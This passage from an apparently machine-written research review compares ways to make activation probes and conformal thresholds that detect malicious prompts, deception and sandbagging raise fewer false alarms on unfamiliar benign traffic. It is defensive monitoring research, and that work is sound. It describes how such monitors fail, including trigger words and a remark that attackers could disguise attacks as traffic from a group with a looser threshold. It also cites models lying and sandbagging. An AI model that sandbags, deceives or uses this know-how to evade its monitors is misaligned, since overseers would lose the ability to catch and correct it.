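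The labels matter more when few false alarms are allowed. At a 1% false positive rate, asking Llama for "malicious" or "benign" raised the true positive rate by 20 points, while asking for "A" or "B" lowered it by 8. On Gemma, asking for "malicious" or "benign" added 24 points, but just telling the model to read carefully added 17.

David and Fomin also tried four kinds of probe that combine scores from all tokens, as production probes do. On average across the three models at their main layers, adding an unrelated fact at the end raised these probes' AUROC by about 1.5 points, and asking for "malicious" or "benign" raised it only about 0.25 points more. For such probes, most of the benefit seems to come from any extra text at the end.

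The added text may help by making different attacks change the model's activations in more similar ways. On Gemma, the directions from benign to malicious activations for different attack sources had an average cosine similarity of 0.18 without the added text and 0.90 with a classification instruction. Llama and Qwen already had a direction that worked well across sources, which may explain Qwen's small gains but not Llama's large ones.

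It is less clear how far the test covers new benign data. David and Fomin compare each dataset's malicious prompts with one shared benign pool. They say that every score came from a probe that had not trained on the dataset being scored, but they don't explicitly say that this includes the benign pool. It probably does, because they warn that differences between the separately trained probes distort the absolute AUROCs. That could hardly happen if a single probe had scored both the malicious and benign prompts in each comparison.

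Even so, the benign shift was mild. The four purely benign datasets are Dolly, OpenOrca, 10k_prompts and softAge, and leaving one out still leaves three for training. The Enron emails, which caused the most false alarms in Fomin's earlier work, are not included. The 1% threshold also comes from the test scores, so these results don't show how many false alarms a threshold set in advance would produce.

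### Choosing which components a probe may use

Fomin had tried removing the directions that best identify datasets, and accuracy fell. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to pick out the directions worth keeping. They began with *principal components*, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. If u_j is the jth component and S is the set of components the probe may use, its score for an activation x is

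score = Σ w_j·(u_j·x) + b, summed over the components in S.

Logistic regression still learns the weights from the original training data. Only the choice of S changes.

Yoo and Skapars trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on Apollo's roleplay dataset and tested them on other Apollo scenarios, including reports about insider trading and *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation). They first searched the top 100 components for those that gave the best AUROC on labeled examples from the test scenario. A developer would not have these examples, so the search only indicates how well a good choice of components could work.

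They then had a language model choose the components without any test data. For each component, the model read the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the difference and rated how likely it was to carry over to new settings. The probe used the 19 components that got the highest rating twice. The AUROCs were:

| Test scenario | Full activations | Components chosen by the language model | Components chosen with test labels |
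|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

A third scenario was uninformative because the ordinary probe already reached 0.874. In a probe trained on all 100 components, the components with the largest weights transferred no better than the full activations. This fits the idea that the probe had learned features of the roleplays as well as features of deception.

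The honest trading reports and evaluation answers came from scenarios absent from training, so the test did include new benign data. But the lies also changed, and AUROC can't separate the effects of the two changes. If honest and deceptive scores follow bell curves of equal width, the improvement in AUROC would raise the TPR at a 1% FPR from about 6% to 26% on trading reports, but only from about 3% to 4% on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars tested one language model and one training set, and they did not check whether the new probes flag ordinary chat or requested fiction.

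### Broad synthetic training data

Developers can also have a language model write varied training conversations. When McKenzie and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, it relied too much on particular words, so they had it invent situations first and then write several conversations about each. They also removed examples that a word-counting classifier could label from words such as "trivial".

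McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the resulting conversations and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes, tool use and posts about mental health. The mean AUROC was above 0.91. But at a 1% FPR, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language-model judge caught 55%.

Half of each outside dataset consisted of low-stakes examples, so the test included unseen benign data. However, McKenzie and colleagues used samples from four of the datasets to choose the probe's design, so only two were completely new. On one of these, the probes beat every language-model detector except the one based on Llama-3.3-70B. On the other, which consists of mental health posts, the probes did worse than almost all the language-model detectors, and McKenzie and colleagues don't know why.

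Trigger words also still caused false alarms. The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same question without the word "emergency".

The study doesn't show how much the variety helped, because it includes no comparable probe trained on narrower data and tested on the outside datasets. Within the synthetic data, probes trained on one language, length or tone worked about as well on the others. This suggests that varying these features may not have been necessary.

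A later study varied the kinds of conversation directly. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes for high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each probe's data covered four to six kinds of conversation. Checkervarty measured how well a probe trained on one kind worked on the others, and how much of the gain from training remained without the kind used for testing. The table gives medians:

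| What the probe detects | AUROC on other kinds, generated data | AUROC on other kinds, real data | Gain kept without the tested kind, generated data | Gain kept without the tested kind, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.98 | 0.87 | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 | 90% | 76% |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 | about 67% | 51% |

Training on one kind of conversation is nearly enough for a probe to detect high stakes in the other kinds, but a probe that detects instruction-following needs examples of each kind, though not many. With the right kind of data, half the improvement typically came within about 7 to 17 examples, whatever the probe detected.

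Detecting lies is probably more like detecting instruction-following than detecting high stakes. Training deception probes on a few writing styles helped them detect deception in other styles, but Hopkins and colleagues found that training on several types of lie helped little with new types. A developer could run Checkervarty's test on a small dataset before paying for a large one.

We can't tell from Checkervarty's results how much of the benefit comes from benign variety, because leaving out a kind of conversation removes both its positive and its negative examples. Training also stopped based on performance on validation data from the same sources as the test data, which gave the probes some advantage on the "unseen" kinds.

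### Following activations from layer to layer

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* uses the whole sequence of layers, whereas most probes read a single layer. At each layer, the method finds the direction that best separates harmful from harmless training prompts, allowing for variation within each group. It then computes the cosine similarity between that direction and a new prompt's activation at the last token.

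On Llama, this value rose in 83% of the steps from one layer to the next for jailbreaks, compared with 49% for benign prompts, about the rate expected by chance. A tiny neural network classifies each prompt from seven numbers that summarize the sequence of values, including the final value, the total rise and the layer where the value first becomes high.

The researchers trained the detector on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and measured false alarms on seven other benign sets. The figures cover four language models:

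| Benign set | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions) | 2.9–6.1% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 2.1–2.9% |
| MT-Bench (chat questions) | 0–1.2% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) | 0.4–0.6% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 0.3–0.6% |
| Codex (code) | 0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% |

This is a direct test on unseen benign data, and the average false alarm rate is only 1.1% to 1.4%. But that average weights mathematics problems and ordinary instructions equally. For an assistant whose traffic resembles Alpaca, the rate would be roughly three to four times as high. None of the sets focuses on fiction, email or long documents.

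The researchers ran no other detector on these seven sets, so the results also don't show whether following the layers reduces false alarms. On tests that mix harmful and harmless prompts, adding the layer-to-layer information to the final value raised the average F1 score from 87.8 to 89.3 on the best model.

The choice of training data mattered much more. Training on the Aegis safety dataset instead of WildGuardMix lowered F1 by 9 to 11 points on XSTest, which includes harmless but alarming prompts. Single-layer detectors scored even lower after the same change, so the method may help somewhat with unfamiliar data, but its performance still clearly depends on the training data.

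### Training on the model's own outputs

Researchers often train probes on *off-policy* data, meaning text that the monitored model didn't write. *On-policy* data is the model's own output. The LessWrong post *testing few shot coup probes* created off-policy malicious examples by adding "I HATE YOU" to the end of the model's ordinary answers, and on-policy ones by instructing the model to write that ending itself.

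If the benign examples are the model's own answers and the malicious ones are edited, a probe can learn to recognize text the model would not have written. It might then miss misbehavior the model produces naturally and flag harmless text from another source. Using the model's own outputs for both classes removes this cue.

According to Checkervarty, Kirch and colleagues found in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2026) that how researchers generate training data matters much more for some behaviors than for others, and most for those defined by intent. They also concluded that handling a new domain may require much more varied training data. If so, on-policy data alone will not prevent false alarms on unfamiliar benign traffic.

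A related approach is to add labeled examples from the setting where the probe will be used, whether or not the monitored model wrote them. McKenzie and colleagues found that 32 such examples, half of them low-stakes, improved their probe trained on synthetic data. With more examples, the probe beat their best prompted language model. The synthetic data still helped when they had 256 real examples.

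Checkervarty found a similar advantage for real data. Probes trained with real conversations of the same kind as the test reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, compared with 0.84 to 0.96 for probes trained with generated conversations of that kind. In both studies, the added benign examples came from the same sources as the benign test cases. The results therefore show that training on benign data from the test sources helps, but they give little evidence about how detectors handle benign data from unfamiliar sources.

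### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

*Conformal calibration* leaves the detector alone and changes how the developer sets its threshold. The developer scores n benign cases that were not used for training. A new case x then receives the value

p(x) = (1 + number of those scores at least as high as x's) / (n + 1),

and the detector flags it if p(x) is at most α, the desired false positive rate. With 999 benign cases and α = 1%, it flags x if no more than nine of them score as high.

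This works if the benign cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. A new benign case is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten. Ties can only make a flag less likely. The guarantee holds for any score distribution, but it covers only false alarms.

The 1% is also an average over possible calibration samples. In *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a BERT spam and phishing classifier calibrated on 100 emails had a mean FPR of 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so some individual thresholds gave an FPR above 1%.

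Bista and colleagues compared conformal calibration with ordinary thresholds. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, conformal calibration lowered the false positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8% and the true positive rate from 94% to 88%. Part of the difference probably comes from how the ordinary method handled ties, since Claude gave only 11 different scores. A threshold that actually kept the false positive rate below 1% on similar validation emails would be very unlikely to produce a rate of 4% on the test emails.

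Another test used different sources of harmless email for calibration and evaluation. After calibration on Enron emails, BERT flagged 2.1% of harmless SpamAssassin emails instead of the intended 1%. When calibrated on SpamAssassin itself, it flagged 1.1%. GPT-4o flagged 1.7% of harmless Enron emails after calibration on SpamAssassin, while Claude stayed below 1% in both directions. The shift was limited because BERT's training data apparently included both sources, and only its threshold was set using one source alone.

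When benign traffic changes, the limit on the FPR becomes α + ε, where ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new traffic assign to any event. If α is 1% and 10% of benign traffic comes from a new group while the rest is unchanged, ε is at most 10%, so the FPR can't exceed 11%. If all of the traffic comes from a completely different group, ε can be 1, which makes the limit useless.

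### Separate thresholds for each group

A conformal limit applies to the overall FPR, so small groups of cases can still have much higher rates. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites a proof that no conformal method can guarantee the right rate for every possible kind of case without assumptions about the data. But a developer can calibrate separately for a few known groups.

In the earlier example with bell curves, the detector caught only 57% of misbehavior when a single threshold kept both groups' FPRs at or below 1%. With a separate threshold for each group, it would catch 95% of misbehavior in the familiar group and 57% in the new one. If 10% of misbehavior occurred in the new group, the detector would catch about 91% overall. But people who know the thresholds might disguise their attacks as traffic from the new group, which has the higher threshold.

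Each group also needs enough benign cases. The smallest possible p(x) is 1/(n + 1), so with fewer than 99 cases, a detector with a 1% limit can never flag anything. Small groups can share a threshold, but the guarantee for each group then weakens the more its scores differ from those of the others, according to *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026), which uses conformal methods to filter false claims.

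Other methods deal with changes in the mixture of groups. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which group a case belongs to, and its guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are on average. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new ones. On MMLU questions, it met its target more reliably than standard conformal prediction did.

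None of these methods can supply benign scores from a group that nobody has sampled. Chen and colleagues' calibration by cluster also needs examples from the new sources, including labeled misbehavior.

### Comparison of the designs

The results in this table come from different tests and can't be used to rank the designs.

| Design | Data it needs | Benign shift tested | Result | Remaining failure |
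|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification instruction | Labeled prompts from several datasets | Probably unseen datasets, but mostly ordinary prompts | AUROC rises by 0.6 to 3.8 points with real labels | False alarms at a preset threshold are unknown |
| Selected components | Labeled honest and deceptive answers, and a language model to choose components | Honest answers in new scenarios | AUROC rises from 0.706 to 0.881 and from 0.606 to 0.662 | It would probably miss most lies at a 1% FPR |
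| Broad synthetic data | Generated conversations of many kinds | Low-stakes cases from six outside datasets, two of them fully held out | Mean AUROC above 0.91, with 43% caught at a 1% FPR | Trigger words cause false alarms, and some kinds of data don't help with others |
| Layer-to-layer path | Labeled harmful and harmless prompts | Seven unseen benign sets | 1.1–1.4% flagged on average, but up to 6.1% of Alpaca | Fiction, email and long documents are untested |
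| The model's own outputs or samples from deployment | Labeled examples from each new setting | None in the tests of deployment samples | 32 deployment samples improve AUROC, while the effect of data generation varies by behavior | New sources need new labels |
| Conformal threshold | Benign cases representative of future traffic | Harmless emails from another source | Up to 2.1% flagged with a 1% target | The guarantee doesn't cover changed traffic |
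| Threshold for each group | At least 99 benign cases per group for a 1% limit | None for an unseen group | Average FPR limited in each known group | New groups have no guarantee, and groups with high thresholds have more missed cases |
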